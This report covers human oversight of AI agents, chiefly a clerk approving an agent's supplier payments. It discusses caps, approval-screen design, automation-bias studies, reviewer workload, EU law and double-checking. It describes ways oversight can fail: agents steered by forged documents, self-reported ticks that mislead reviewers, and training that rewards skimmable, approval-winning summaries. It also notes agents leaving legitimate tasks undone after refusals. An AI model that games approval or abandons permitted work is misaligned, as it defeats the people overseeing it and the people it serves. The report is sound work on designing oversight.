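The clerk is expected to approve roughly 11 wrong payments, about seven to real suppliers and four fraudulent ones to changed bank accounts. Suppose the company recovers 80% of the first group and none of the second. The unrecovered loss is then about $11,000 a month, and the four fraudulent payments account for nearly three-quarters of it. A company that ranked its errors by number would concentrate on the overpayments to real suppliers instead.

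Some irreversible actions have a reversible substitute. Instead of deleting files, an agent can move them to a recycle bin that empties after 30 days, and payment software can hold the first payment to a new account for two days while someone phones the supplier. Where no substitute exists, as with publishing a secret, a sensible limit is zero, meaning the agent can never act on a single click of approval.

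### Choosing the size of a cap

Cap sizes should come from the company's own records. The following order works because each step narrows what the next one has to cover:

1. Separate the actions that nobody can undo, and give them a substitute, a delay or a limit of zero.
2. Decide how much the company could lose before it noticed, and divide that by the number of days it takes to notice. If the company can bear a loss of $300,000 and checks its bank statements every five working days, the daily cap is $60,000. Its right payments average $98,000 a day, so that cap would stop ordinary business. Checking the statements every two days would allow a daily cap of $150,000.
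3. Divide the total into smaller ones. If right payments vary by about $80,000 from month to month (one standard deviation), $40,000 of wrong payments disappears in the variation. A monthly cap tight enough to leave only $80,000 of room would block legitimate payments in about one month in six. A single supplier's bills vary much less. If one supplier normally charges about $6,000 a month, a cap of $7,500 will stop a duplicate invoice for $2,000.
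4. Set the per-payment cap by comparing the losses it would prevent with the work it would hold up.
5. Apply the proposed caps to the past six months of payments before switching them on, and count the right payments they would have stopped as well as the known wrong ones.
6. Put an end date on every temporary increase, and look for payments that cluster under the limit.

Companies are most likely to go too far at the fourth step, because a lower limit always looks safer. Suppose the payment company lowers its cap from $5,000 to $3,000 and sends anything larger to a finance manager. In a typical month, 150 correct payments and three wrong ones exceed $3,000, and the wrong ones average $4,000. The clerk, who catches 13.6% of wrong payments, would have let about $10,400 of that money through. If the manager catches half, $6,000 still gets through, so the lower cap saves about $4,400. Reviewing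 all 153 payments at $40 of staff time each costs about $6,100, and 150 suppliers wait longer for their money.

If six wrong payments were above $3,000 instead of three, the saving would double and the lower cap would pay for itself. The worst case would be the same either way, because a thousand payments of $3,000 still exceed the $2.2 million total. The per-payment cap would have to fall below $2,200 to lower the worst case.

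Strict limits also leave work unfinished. In another part of their experiment, Stettler and colleagues let agents pay refunds only after completing certain steps. This rule prevented every premature refund. It blocked an attempt in 20 of 60 runs, and in six of those the agent never went on to complete a valid refund. In the tests by Zhao and Lin, the two models that most reliably avoided forbidden actions left 12% and 16% of legitimate tasks incomplete. A third model, Gemini 4, was almost as safe and left only 6% incomplete, so some of the lost work is due to the choice of agent rather than the strictness of the limit. Before loosening a cap that holds up too many correct payments, the company should check whether the agent is giving up after a refusal when it could have passed the request to a person.

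## Choosing what the reviewer sees, when, and with what disclosure

Every payment below the cap still depends on the clerk, who can judge only what the approval screen shows. The screen's designer decides whether the clerk forms an opinion before reading the agent's, whether the screen gives a verdict or only the evidence, how much of the agent's work the clerk reviews at once, and who writes the description of that work. The designer can also add labels and warnings, which take almost no effort to add but have had mixed results.

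### Asking for a judgement first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think at the moment of decision, such as requiring doctors to complete a checklist or rule out an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of them wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before the suggestion appeared.

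| Choosing the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion behind an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The obstacles made people less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but people without any AI still did far better on those questions. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that the obstacles lowered accuracy by about five points on the questions where the AI was right. That could still be worthwhile for an approval step. If the payment clerk's catch rate rose by the same 16 points, the company would stop about three more wrong payments a month, worth $6,400, while a five-point rise in false refusals would cost about $980. The clerk would also spend longer on all 1,000 payments.

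The benefit may not have come from deciding first. The 48% figure combines results from all three obstacles, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them, so a simple delay may help as much. When they also scored the choice of replacement, the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. Participants who gave a design higher ratings for liking or trust tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that asks clerks which approval screen they prefer might choose the wrong one.

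Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In the chat experiments by Jones and colleagues, every participant recorded an answer before talking to the adviser, and many still abandoned a correct answer.

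Some designers instead ask the reviewer questions after the recommendation appears. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks and the resulting drafts. Three of the five plans contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps, another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

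People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, while those who considered what-if questions accepted the most, even more than the group given no questions. Only the difference between the two kinds of question was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that looking for assumptions works better than an ordinary screen. It does show that a thoughtful-sounding question can be useless. Yet participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful.

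Whether or not a first judgement improves the decision, it helps the company measure how the recommendation sways the reviewer. If the clerk marks each payment "pay" or "hold" before seeing the recommendation, the company can count how often the clerk then changes a "hold" to a "pay", and how many of those changes were mistakes. These changes don't appear in an ordinary approval log, which contains only the final click.

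### Showing the evidence without a verdict

A designer could go further and leave out the recommendation, so the clerk sees only the evidence for and against paying. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared such a display with several that included a recommendation. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. The sets included words that suggested a false theme. One group worked without AI. Three groups saw a recommendation from GPT-4 that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. A fifth group saw no recommendation but could explore the evidence and its uncertainty.

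Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, nor did *d′*, the measure of discrimination. What changed was how much evidence people needed before saying that the theme was there. Benk and Miller measured this with the criterion

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)],

where a hit is finding a theme that is present, a false alarm is finding one that isn't, and a lower *c* means that the person says yes on weaker evidence. (The letter *c* here is not the catch rate.) Compared with people working alone, *c* was 0.19 lower with a bare recommendation and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. The group that saw only evidence did not differ significantly from people working alone.

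A shift of that size would matter at an approval step. Suppose a clerk working from the documents alone catches 75% of wrong payments and refuses 10 correct ones a month. Suppose also that a bare recommendation moves the clerk's threshold towards approving but doesn't change the clerk's ability to tell wrong payments from correct ones. A shift of 0.19 would lower the catch rate to about 69%. A shift of 0.34 would lower it to about 63% and reduce refusals of correct payments to about four a month.

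This calculation assumes that the recommendation pushes people towards approving, but the puzzle experiment can't establish that. Its participants became more willing to answer yes to "Is the theme there?" The same shift would lead to more wrong approvals if reviewers were asked "Is this payment in order?", but more refusals if they were asked "Is anything wrong with this payment?" The wording of the question might therefore matter a good deal, but Benk and Miller did not vary it. They also report that people who knew more about the task were better at telling whether the theme was there but had no different threshold for saying yes, and conclude that experts are just as susceptible. Their participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, which is weak evidence about accountants.

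The evidence-only group took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for the group with a bare recommendation. An extra 20 seconds on each of 1,000 payments a month adds up to about five and a half hours, which is manageable. The same delay is probably too long for a developer who answers a permission prompt every minute.

Leaving out information can also make reviewers rely more on wrong answers. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw a partial AI solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw the complete solution. A model that chooses which evidence to show can also steer the reviewer. A payment screen can avoid this by showing the same records, such as the order, the contract and the supplier's payment history, whatever the agent recommends.

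### Reviewing a plan or each step

An agent that carries out a long task can ask for approval once, with a plan, or before each step. Plans may get more scrutiny, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them. A plan also lets the reviewer see related actions together. For example, a clerk who approves a week's payments as a list can see that three of them are for the same order.

In a study with 48 participants, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent that operates websites. Agents took problematic actions less often under the strategies built around a plan, but people using those strategies were not correspondingly better at stopping a problematic action once it was under way. The lower rate may be because people corrected the plan or because a plan leaves the agent less room to improvise. Chen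 and colleagues conclude that the harder problem is getting people to recognise that a risky moment needs their judgement.

Many of those moments come after the planning stage. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that lets users edit its plan before it starts. They asked 12 employees of a large technology company to use it to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed runs gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. They couldn't have caught this mistake in the plan, because the agent made the estimate while carrying out the plan.

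A clear summary of the agent's steps doesn't solve this. In a second study, 12 employees judged the results of finished runs using three kinds of summary. When the result was wrong, they judged correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of what the agent had done, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The summaries covered different tasks, which may explain some of the gap, but the participants' explanations support the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little besides the process.

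These were reviews after the fact, with no money or files at stake, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had only 12 people in each study. Still, together with the 48-person comparison, the results support combining approval of the plan with a pause whenever the agent departs from it, fills a gap with an assumption or reaches an irreversible step. Existing products already mix levels of oversight. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

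The same document describes an option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that lets a person change the details of an action before it runs. Several Magentic-UI users asked for a similar way to propose an alternative when the agent requested approval. Without such an option, a clerk who thinks an invoice is $40 too high must either pay it in full or delay the whole payment.

### Describing the action

Suppose an approval screen shows "Pay $1,900 to Harlow Heating". That text may come from the agent or from the payment instruction that the bank will receive, and the reviewer can't tell which by looking at it. If the agent has misread a document or is repeating a fraudster's claim, only a description built from the instruction will show where the money is going.

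One Magentic-UI user who was ordering pizza believed the agent's log when it listed three items added to the cart, even though the browser open beside the log showed only two items in the cart.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant part of the agent's record. The marks were based on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the requirement still got a tick. In a third study, another 12 people found errors faster with this display than with the ordinary one (in about 230 seconds instead of 271), but were right about as often (77% of the time, against 73%). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the result was correct, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared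 with 3.6 with the ordinary display. The sample is too small for precise figures, but false ticks are an obvious possible cause of the higher confidence.

A description generated from the action avoids false ticks of this kind, but even an accurate description, such as the command "python3 setup.py", can give the reviewer very little information. The reviewer needs to know the action's effect. Software can often work this out in advance, for instance by listing the files that a delete command would remove, or by comparing the account number in a payment with the one used last time. Where it can't, the screen should show that the effect is unknown.

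People respond well to a visible discrepancy. In the coding experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, participants often missed silent defects but readily caught faults that made a check fail. In interviews for the same research, one person said an AI's citation of a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". A red warning that two account numbers differ makes a defect visible that would otherwise be silent.

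Software can't compute everything that matters. An agent may assume that "the March invoice" means the invoice dated in March rather than the one due in March, and no field in the payment instruction records that choice. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a test for monitors, which are programs that read the record of an agent's run and look for important choices the agent didn't mention to the user. A monitor must also cite the evidence so that a person can check its claim.

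Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers catch more wrong actions when the description is generated from the action itself than when the model writes it. The case for the generated description is mostly logical, since a clerk who never sees the real account number can't notice that it has changed. The agent's own rationale sometimes helps people find errors, though it also increases reliance. It can stay, but it should be in a separate box labeled as the agent's. Many reviewers will ignore the rationale anyway. Several of the software practitioners interviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* skip the agent's displayed reasoning or give up on it because there is too much to read.

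### Disclosing that the adviser is an AI and can be wrong

Labeling a recommendation as AI-generated is honest, but it probably won't make the clerk harder to persuade. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by about ten percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels didn't significantly change the size of the shift.

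Marusich and colleagues review other research in which such labels reduced trust in the text. The findings are compatible, because people can trust an adviser less and still follow its advice just as often, as the students in the chat experiments did. In the grading experiment by Goulas and colleagues, the AI label even made teachers stick more closely to grades that were too harsh. The clerk at an approval step normally knows that the recommendation comes from an AI, so the label adds no information.

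General warnings about mistakes have a slightly better record. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer difficult questions, including logic questions from the LSAT, before and after seeing a language model's advice. The advice came with a permanent disclaimer, with its uncertain passages highlighted, or without the final answer. According to Marusich and colleagues' summary, the disclaimer tended to improve appropriate reliance, meaning that people more often followed good advice and rejected bad advice. The other two interventions could reduce over-reliance but slowed people down. Bo and colleagues are more guarded, and conclude that the interventions reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. A disclaimer is free, but a company shouldn't count on it to stop wrong payments.

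An overall error rate is more specific than a disclaimer, but it could do harm. If the screen shows that the agent is wrong 2% of the time, a sensible clerk will conclude that nearly every payment is fine. The error rate for the kind of payment under review is much more useful. Suppose 20 payments a month go to newly changed bank accounts and four of those are fraudulent, an error rate of 20%. By the threshold formula and costs used earlier, the clerk should approve an ordinary payment if the evidence fits a right payment at least twice as well as a wrong one. For a payment to a changed account, the evidence should fit at least 25 times as well. A letter that looks genuine is far weaker evidence than that, but a phone call to a known number might be strong enough.

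#### Uncertainty about the case at hand

The agent could also report its confidence about each payment. Buçinca and colleagues showed people the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was uncertain, but these people did no better than those who saw only the suggestion and explanation. Marusich and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own in which uncertainty information did improve decisions, though it used conventional prediction software instead of a language model. In the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a stated probability did not improve overall accuracy.

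The usefulness of a confidence percentage depends largely on its accuracy. An agent deceived by a forged letter may report 96% confidence, which will falsely reassure the clerk. The clerk also can't tell from a percentage what to check. "No record that anyone has confirmed the new account" describes the same doubt and gives the clerk something to check. In the second Magentic-UI study, participants asked for displays that showed when the agent had failed to find something, and one complained that two of the summaries conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any".

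### Disclosing an interest in approval

The company that operates an agent may gain when the clerk approves. A vendor might charge a fee for each payment processed, or take a commission from a supplier that its agent recommends. An experiment with human advisers shows how disclosing such a conflict of interest can make matters worse.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly. An adviser who had examined the jar more closely suggested a figure to each of them. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, others when it was high. When the experimenters disclosed that an adviser earned more from high estimates, the advisers inflated their figures further, and the estimators discounted the advice too little to make up for it. The estimators ended up less accurate and with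 less money than when nobody told them about the conflict.

The researchers offered two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect their advice to be discounted, or they may feel free to mislead someone who has had fair warning. The first could apply even if an agent feels nothing, because an operator that rewards it for approvals could end up training it to argue harder when a warning is on the screen. No evidence here shows that this happens. The estimators' mistake carries over more directly, because a clerk who reads "the vendor earns a fee on this payment" can't tell how much to discount the recommendation.

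In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that when an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, people trusted the adviser less but felt more pressure to comply, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A clerk is unlikely to worry about offending software, but might feel similar pressure if their own manager bought the system. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could refuse a conflict of interest were more likely to refuse it if they would have to disclose it.

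That last result suggests that disclosure is most useful before a company signs a contract with its vendor. The company can require the vendor to disclose fees and commissions then, while it can still insist on a flat charge. If the vendor keeps some financial interest in what the clerk approves, the screen can show the clerk a fact to weigh against the recommendation. "Another approved supplier charges $1,720 for this job" helps the clerk more than a statement that the vendor receives commission on the $1,900 option.

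### One payment, before and after

Suppose the agent recommends paying Harlow Heating $1,900 for a boiler repair. The invoice is a forgery with the right amount and a new bank account, and the agent has read a forged letter about the change of bank. On the company's present screen, the clerk sees the recommendation, three sentences of rationale and two buttons. The redesigned screen has two stages:

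| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The recommendation comes first | The records come first, and the clerk marks "pay", "hold" or "refuse"; the recommendation and rationale then appear, and the clerk confirms or changes the decision |
| Amount | Agent: "The amount matches the order." | Invoice $1,900, order $1,900, with links to both |
| Bank account | Absent | In red: this payment goes to an account ending 7731; the last 14 went to one ending 2048 |
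| Reason for the new account | Agent: "The supplier changed banks in March." | Letter received 3 March; no confirmation on file |
| Contract | Agent: "The contract covers this repair." | The text of clause 4.2, beside the invoice lines for parts and labour |
| Warning | "AI can make mistakes." | "One in five payments to a changed account has been wrong." |
| Agent's confidence | 96% | Removed |
| Choices | One click to approve; a written reason to refuse | One click for each choice; "hold" brings up the supplier's phone number |

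The payment software takes the two account numbers from the instruction and the payment history, so nothing the agent writes can change them. The phone number comes from the supplier's record as it stood before the letter arrived, since a forged letter may well include a forged number. Each of the three choices takes one click, so that refusing takes no more effort than approving.

The clerk would almost certainly have approved this payment on the old screen. The new screen shows the clerk two different account numbers before any argument for paying, and the clerk can settle the matter with a call. The agent's rationale then repeats the claim about the change of bank, but the clerk has already seen that this claim rests on a letter nobody has confirmed.

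If clerks noticed a changed account as often as participants in the emissions experiment noticed a simple slip (82% of the time), they would catch about three of the four payments a month that go to a fraudster's account. The overall catch rate would rise from about 43% to 60%, saving roughly $6,600 a month that the company could probably never recover. The first judgement might add 20 seconds to each payment, and checking all 20 changed accounts, 16 of them genuine, would take a ten-minute call each. Together, these would take about nine hours a month. These figures are borrowed, and clerks may learn to ignore the red line if they see it 16 times a month for genuine changes. A list of confirmed accounts, enforced by the payment software, would be safer, but whoever decides which accounts go on it would need the same screen.

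The redesign helps less with the eight payments a month that break a rule in the contract. Participants in the emissions experiment missed most errors of this kind even with the rules in view, so displaying clause 4.2 may not be enough. The company could add a line stating the assumption behind the payment, such as "This payment assumes that clause 4.2 covers labour", and ask the clerk to confirm it. The results from Ghosh and colleagues make this worth trying on a few hundred payments, but they are too weak to justify adding the question to every screen.

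## Choosing reviewers, their workload and second approvals

Even with a good approval screen, the reviewer needs to know the work, have time to check it and be free to refuse. The law now requires this for some decisions that affect people's lives.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act applies its most detailed rules to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An agent that recommends supplier payments or shell commands is usually not in this group. The payment company can still use the act as a guide, since it describes a reviewer's job in unusual detail.

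Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, stop it safely, "disregard, override or reverse" any output, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

Knowing about automation errors only partly protects people from them. In Skitka's follow-up flight experiment, students who had learned about these errors beforehand followed fewer wrong directives, but still followed many.

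According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need.

When remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist, produces a match, nobody may act on it until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply to policing, border control, migration or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, so many of the most likely users may be exempt.

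None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Systems already on the market by the applicable date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

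Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender can't avoid this rule by having a clerk click "approve" on every refusal the software recommends. In guidance adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

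The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The European Commission has since proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus took effect, according to the law firm White & Case's briefing *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

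California has a similar test for significant decisions about lending, housing, jobs and similar matters, and businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. Under this test, a human counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The payment company's clerk would fail this test for payments to changed bank accounts, because the original screen leaves out the account number.

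### Whether reviewers can do what the law assumes

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, such as spot an algorithm's mistakes and overrule it at the right times. Worse, the promise of oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to use, and it moves responsibility from the people who chose the algorithm to the people who operate it.

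One reply is that the AI Act requires effective oversight, which a person who merely clicks "approve" doesn't provide. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that effectiveness brings further requirements, such as reviewers staying aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system, and that traditional compliance tests can't easily check these.

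This reply is right about the wording of the act, but it doesn't answer Green's main objection, because a law can demand effective oversight of a task that nobody can oversee effectively. Article 14 also sets no minimum catch rate, so it doesn't settle whether a clerk who catches 43% of wrong payments is effective. It says only that oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

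Green proposed requiring government agencies to produce evidence that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review. A private company has no equivalent of public review, but it can require the same evidence internally. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to document their human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. They would also need evidence that the people who approve payments catch errors, which a chart doesn't provide.

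### Expertise and shortcuts

The best reviewer is usually someone who could have done the work without the agent. In the experiments Romeo and Conti reviewed, experience with the specific task was the most consistent protection against automation bias. For supplier payments, an accounts clerk who knows the suppliers is therefore usually a better choice than a more senior manager who doesn't.

Experts also take shortcuts, though. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers about how they supervise coding agents. Most had at least seven years of programming experience and used agents every day. When they reviewed finished work, they relied on four shortcuts:

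- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One developer said that he looked only at the plan and the result and didn't care what the agent did in between.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes, and expected serious problems to stand out.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit".

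The last shortcut is the most worrying when choosing reviewers, because it leads people to check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. A clerk who knows the company's suppliers but not foreign tax may check a foreign tax invoice less carefully than a familiar one. The company can send such invoices to someone who knows the subject instead of whichever clerk is free.

The developers put more effort into reviewing when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as a necessary response to having more material than anyone can read, not as laziness. If so, telling reviewers to be thorough will change little unless they also get less to review.

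The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. The study is good evidence that experienced people use these shortcuts, but it can't show how much harm the shortcuts do, because nobody measured how many errors they let through.

### Time and volume

The number of reviewers a company needs follows from the time a careful check takes:

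reviewers needed = (requests a day × minutes per check) ÷ minutes of review per person a day.

Suppose a careful check of a payment takes four minutes. The clerk's 50 payments a day then take three hours and 20 minutes, which leaves time for phone calls and other work. If the company grew to 250 payments a day, it would need five clerks to keep the workload the same. A single clerk working a seven-hour day would have about 1.7 minutes for each payment, so even a conscientious clerk would have to skip checks.

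This count should also include corrected requests. Some of the developers said that whenever an agent fixed one problem, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

A company can also reduce the number of payments its clerk reviews. Suppose 300 of the monthly payments are under $200 and, as elsewhere, 2% of them are wrong. Paying all 300 without review would cost at most $1,200 a month in errors and free 20 hours for reviewing larger payments. The added loss would be smaller, because the clerk would have missed some of those errors anyway. But fraudsters may learn about the exemption, so these payments need a separate monthly total and a list of confirmed accounts.

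Short sessions are a sensible precaution, since testers in Anthropic's trial caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. That trial didn't test whether a break restores the catch rate. The company could easily split the day's payments into two sessions and compare the results.

### How reviewing wears down the reviewer

Breaks may help with reviewers' tiredness, but they won't restore lost skills. The central claim of *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who let an agent do the work get less practice at finding evidence, weighing alternatives and noticing when something looks odd. They also lose track of the situation, because they watch the work instead of doing it. Yet rare and difficult cases, where reviewers are needed most, require these abilities.

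Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat people's approvals as a sign that an agent has done well, and may train it on them. If tired reviewers approve anything that reads smoothly, training will reward smooth summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Those make the next reviewer less careful, so the agent gets more approvals. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever developers measure approval but want correct actions.

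This position paper argues from existing research and doesn't test its proposals. Much of that research concerns people who use AI to write or to code, and some of it relies on self-reports. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened in any product. The loss of skill is better supported, since Bainbridge described the same problem in process control in 1983.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They answer that a search engine's user evaluates a page, while an agent's user has to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Adaptation also requires people to find out when they were wrong, which rarely happens in approval queues.

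Developers, in their view, should build agents that make reviewers think at important moments, for instance by having them record a decision before they see the agent's. Most of the measures for the organisations that use agents concern staffing:

| Measure | What it could mean at the payment company |
|---|---|
| Maintaining skill | The clerk prepares ten payments a week from the documents, without the agent |
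| Rotation | Clerks alternate between reviewing payments and other accounts work |
| Enforced breaks | The software stops showing new requests after 25 payments |
| Shifts | Two clerks share the queue at the end of the month |
| Separate roles | The manager who ordered a repair can't approve the payment for it |
| Incentives | No clerk has a target for payments cleared per hour |

Unlike training people to monitor their own attention, breaks, rotation and separate roles don't rely on reviewers to notice when their judgement has declined, so they keep working after it has. Preparing ten payments a week, at four minutes each, would take the clerk about 40 minutes and would show the company whether he or she can still prepare them.

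Separating roles is hardest in software work. The developer who approves an agent's commands is usually the person who wants the task finished, so every refusal delays their own work. A colleague could approve the few irreversible commands while the developer approves the rest.

### Accountability and incentives

Holding people accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias, depending on what they are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly simulated flights with an imperfect automated aid. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong directives than students who were not accountable. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as responding quickly, did not have the same benefit.

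A company that tracks how fast clerks clear the queue therefore holds them accountable for the wrong thing. If it tracks only the wrong payments they approve, a clerk can avoid blame by refusing anything unusual. Accuracy covers both wrong approvals and false refusals, but the company should weight them by cost, because on the earlier figures one wrong approval costs as much as 100 false refusals.

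Accountability worked less well with professionals. In the simulations by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots they would be accountable made no difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The company can't simply assign that feeling, and careful pilots may be more likely to report it.

Whom a reviewer answers to also matters. In their research review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that people think harder when they expect to justify their reasoning to someone whose views they don't know, but tend to conform to those views when they do know them. A clerk who answers to the manager who bought the agent and wants it to succeed may therefore become more willing to approve its recommendations. It would be better for the clerk to answer to an internal auditor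 with no stake in the agent.

Paying reviewers for accuracy is less certain to help. The small accuracy bonus in the emissions experiment made no clear difference. Removing a reward for speed is cheaper than adding one for accuracy and is probably a better place to start.

### Adding a second approval

Many companies require two people to approve a large payment. Suppose each reviewer catches half of all wrong payments. If their mistakes are unrelated, a quarter of the wrong payments will get past both reviewers (0.5 × 0.5), so together they catch 75%.

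Two people who read the same misleading rationale are likely to make related mistakes. Suppose that for eight of the 20 wrong payments, the agent's rationale convinces anyone who reads it. Each reviewer catches an average of ten of the other 12, so each still has a catch rate of 50%. If their mistakes on those 12 are unrelated, together they catch an average of between 11 and 12 of the 20, or about 58%. The second approval then catches fewer than two extra wrong payments, instead of the five it would catch if all their mistakes were unrelated.

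In general, if both reviewers have a catch rate of *c* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then

joint catch rate = 1 − (1 − *c*)² − *ρc*(1 − *c*).

| Correlation between misses | Joint catch rate when each reviewer catches 50% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.67 | 58% |
| 1 | 50% |

Reviewers will still tend to miss the same errors even if they never speak and see no rationale, because some errors are hard for everyone. At the catch rates estimated earlier for each kind of wrong payment, adding a second clerk with the same screen and abilities would raise the number caught from between eight and nine to about 12. Neither clerk could catch the four payments to changed accounts. Multiplying the clerks' overall miss rates would wrongly predict that they catch between 13 and 14.

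Adding a second reviewer can also make both less careful, since each expects the other to catch what they miss. If each reviewer's catch rate fell from 50% to 29%, the pair would catch no more errors than one reviewer at 50%, even if their mistakes were unrelated. Skitka's follow-up experiment gives some reason to worry about this, because adding a second crew member did not reduce the number of wrong directives that students followed.

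#### What hospitals have found

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of them. Only 1% of these received an independent check, in which the second nurse works out the answer without help. In 92.5%, the check was "primed", meaning the second nurse already knew something that could influence the result, such as the dose the first nurse had calculated.

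Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors when the rules required the check, but errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check. That may be because voluntary checks are more careful, or because the nurses who volunteer are more careful anyway. So few of the checks were independent that the study can't show how well independent checks work.

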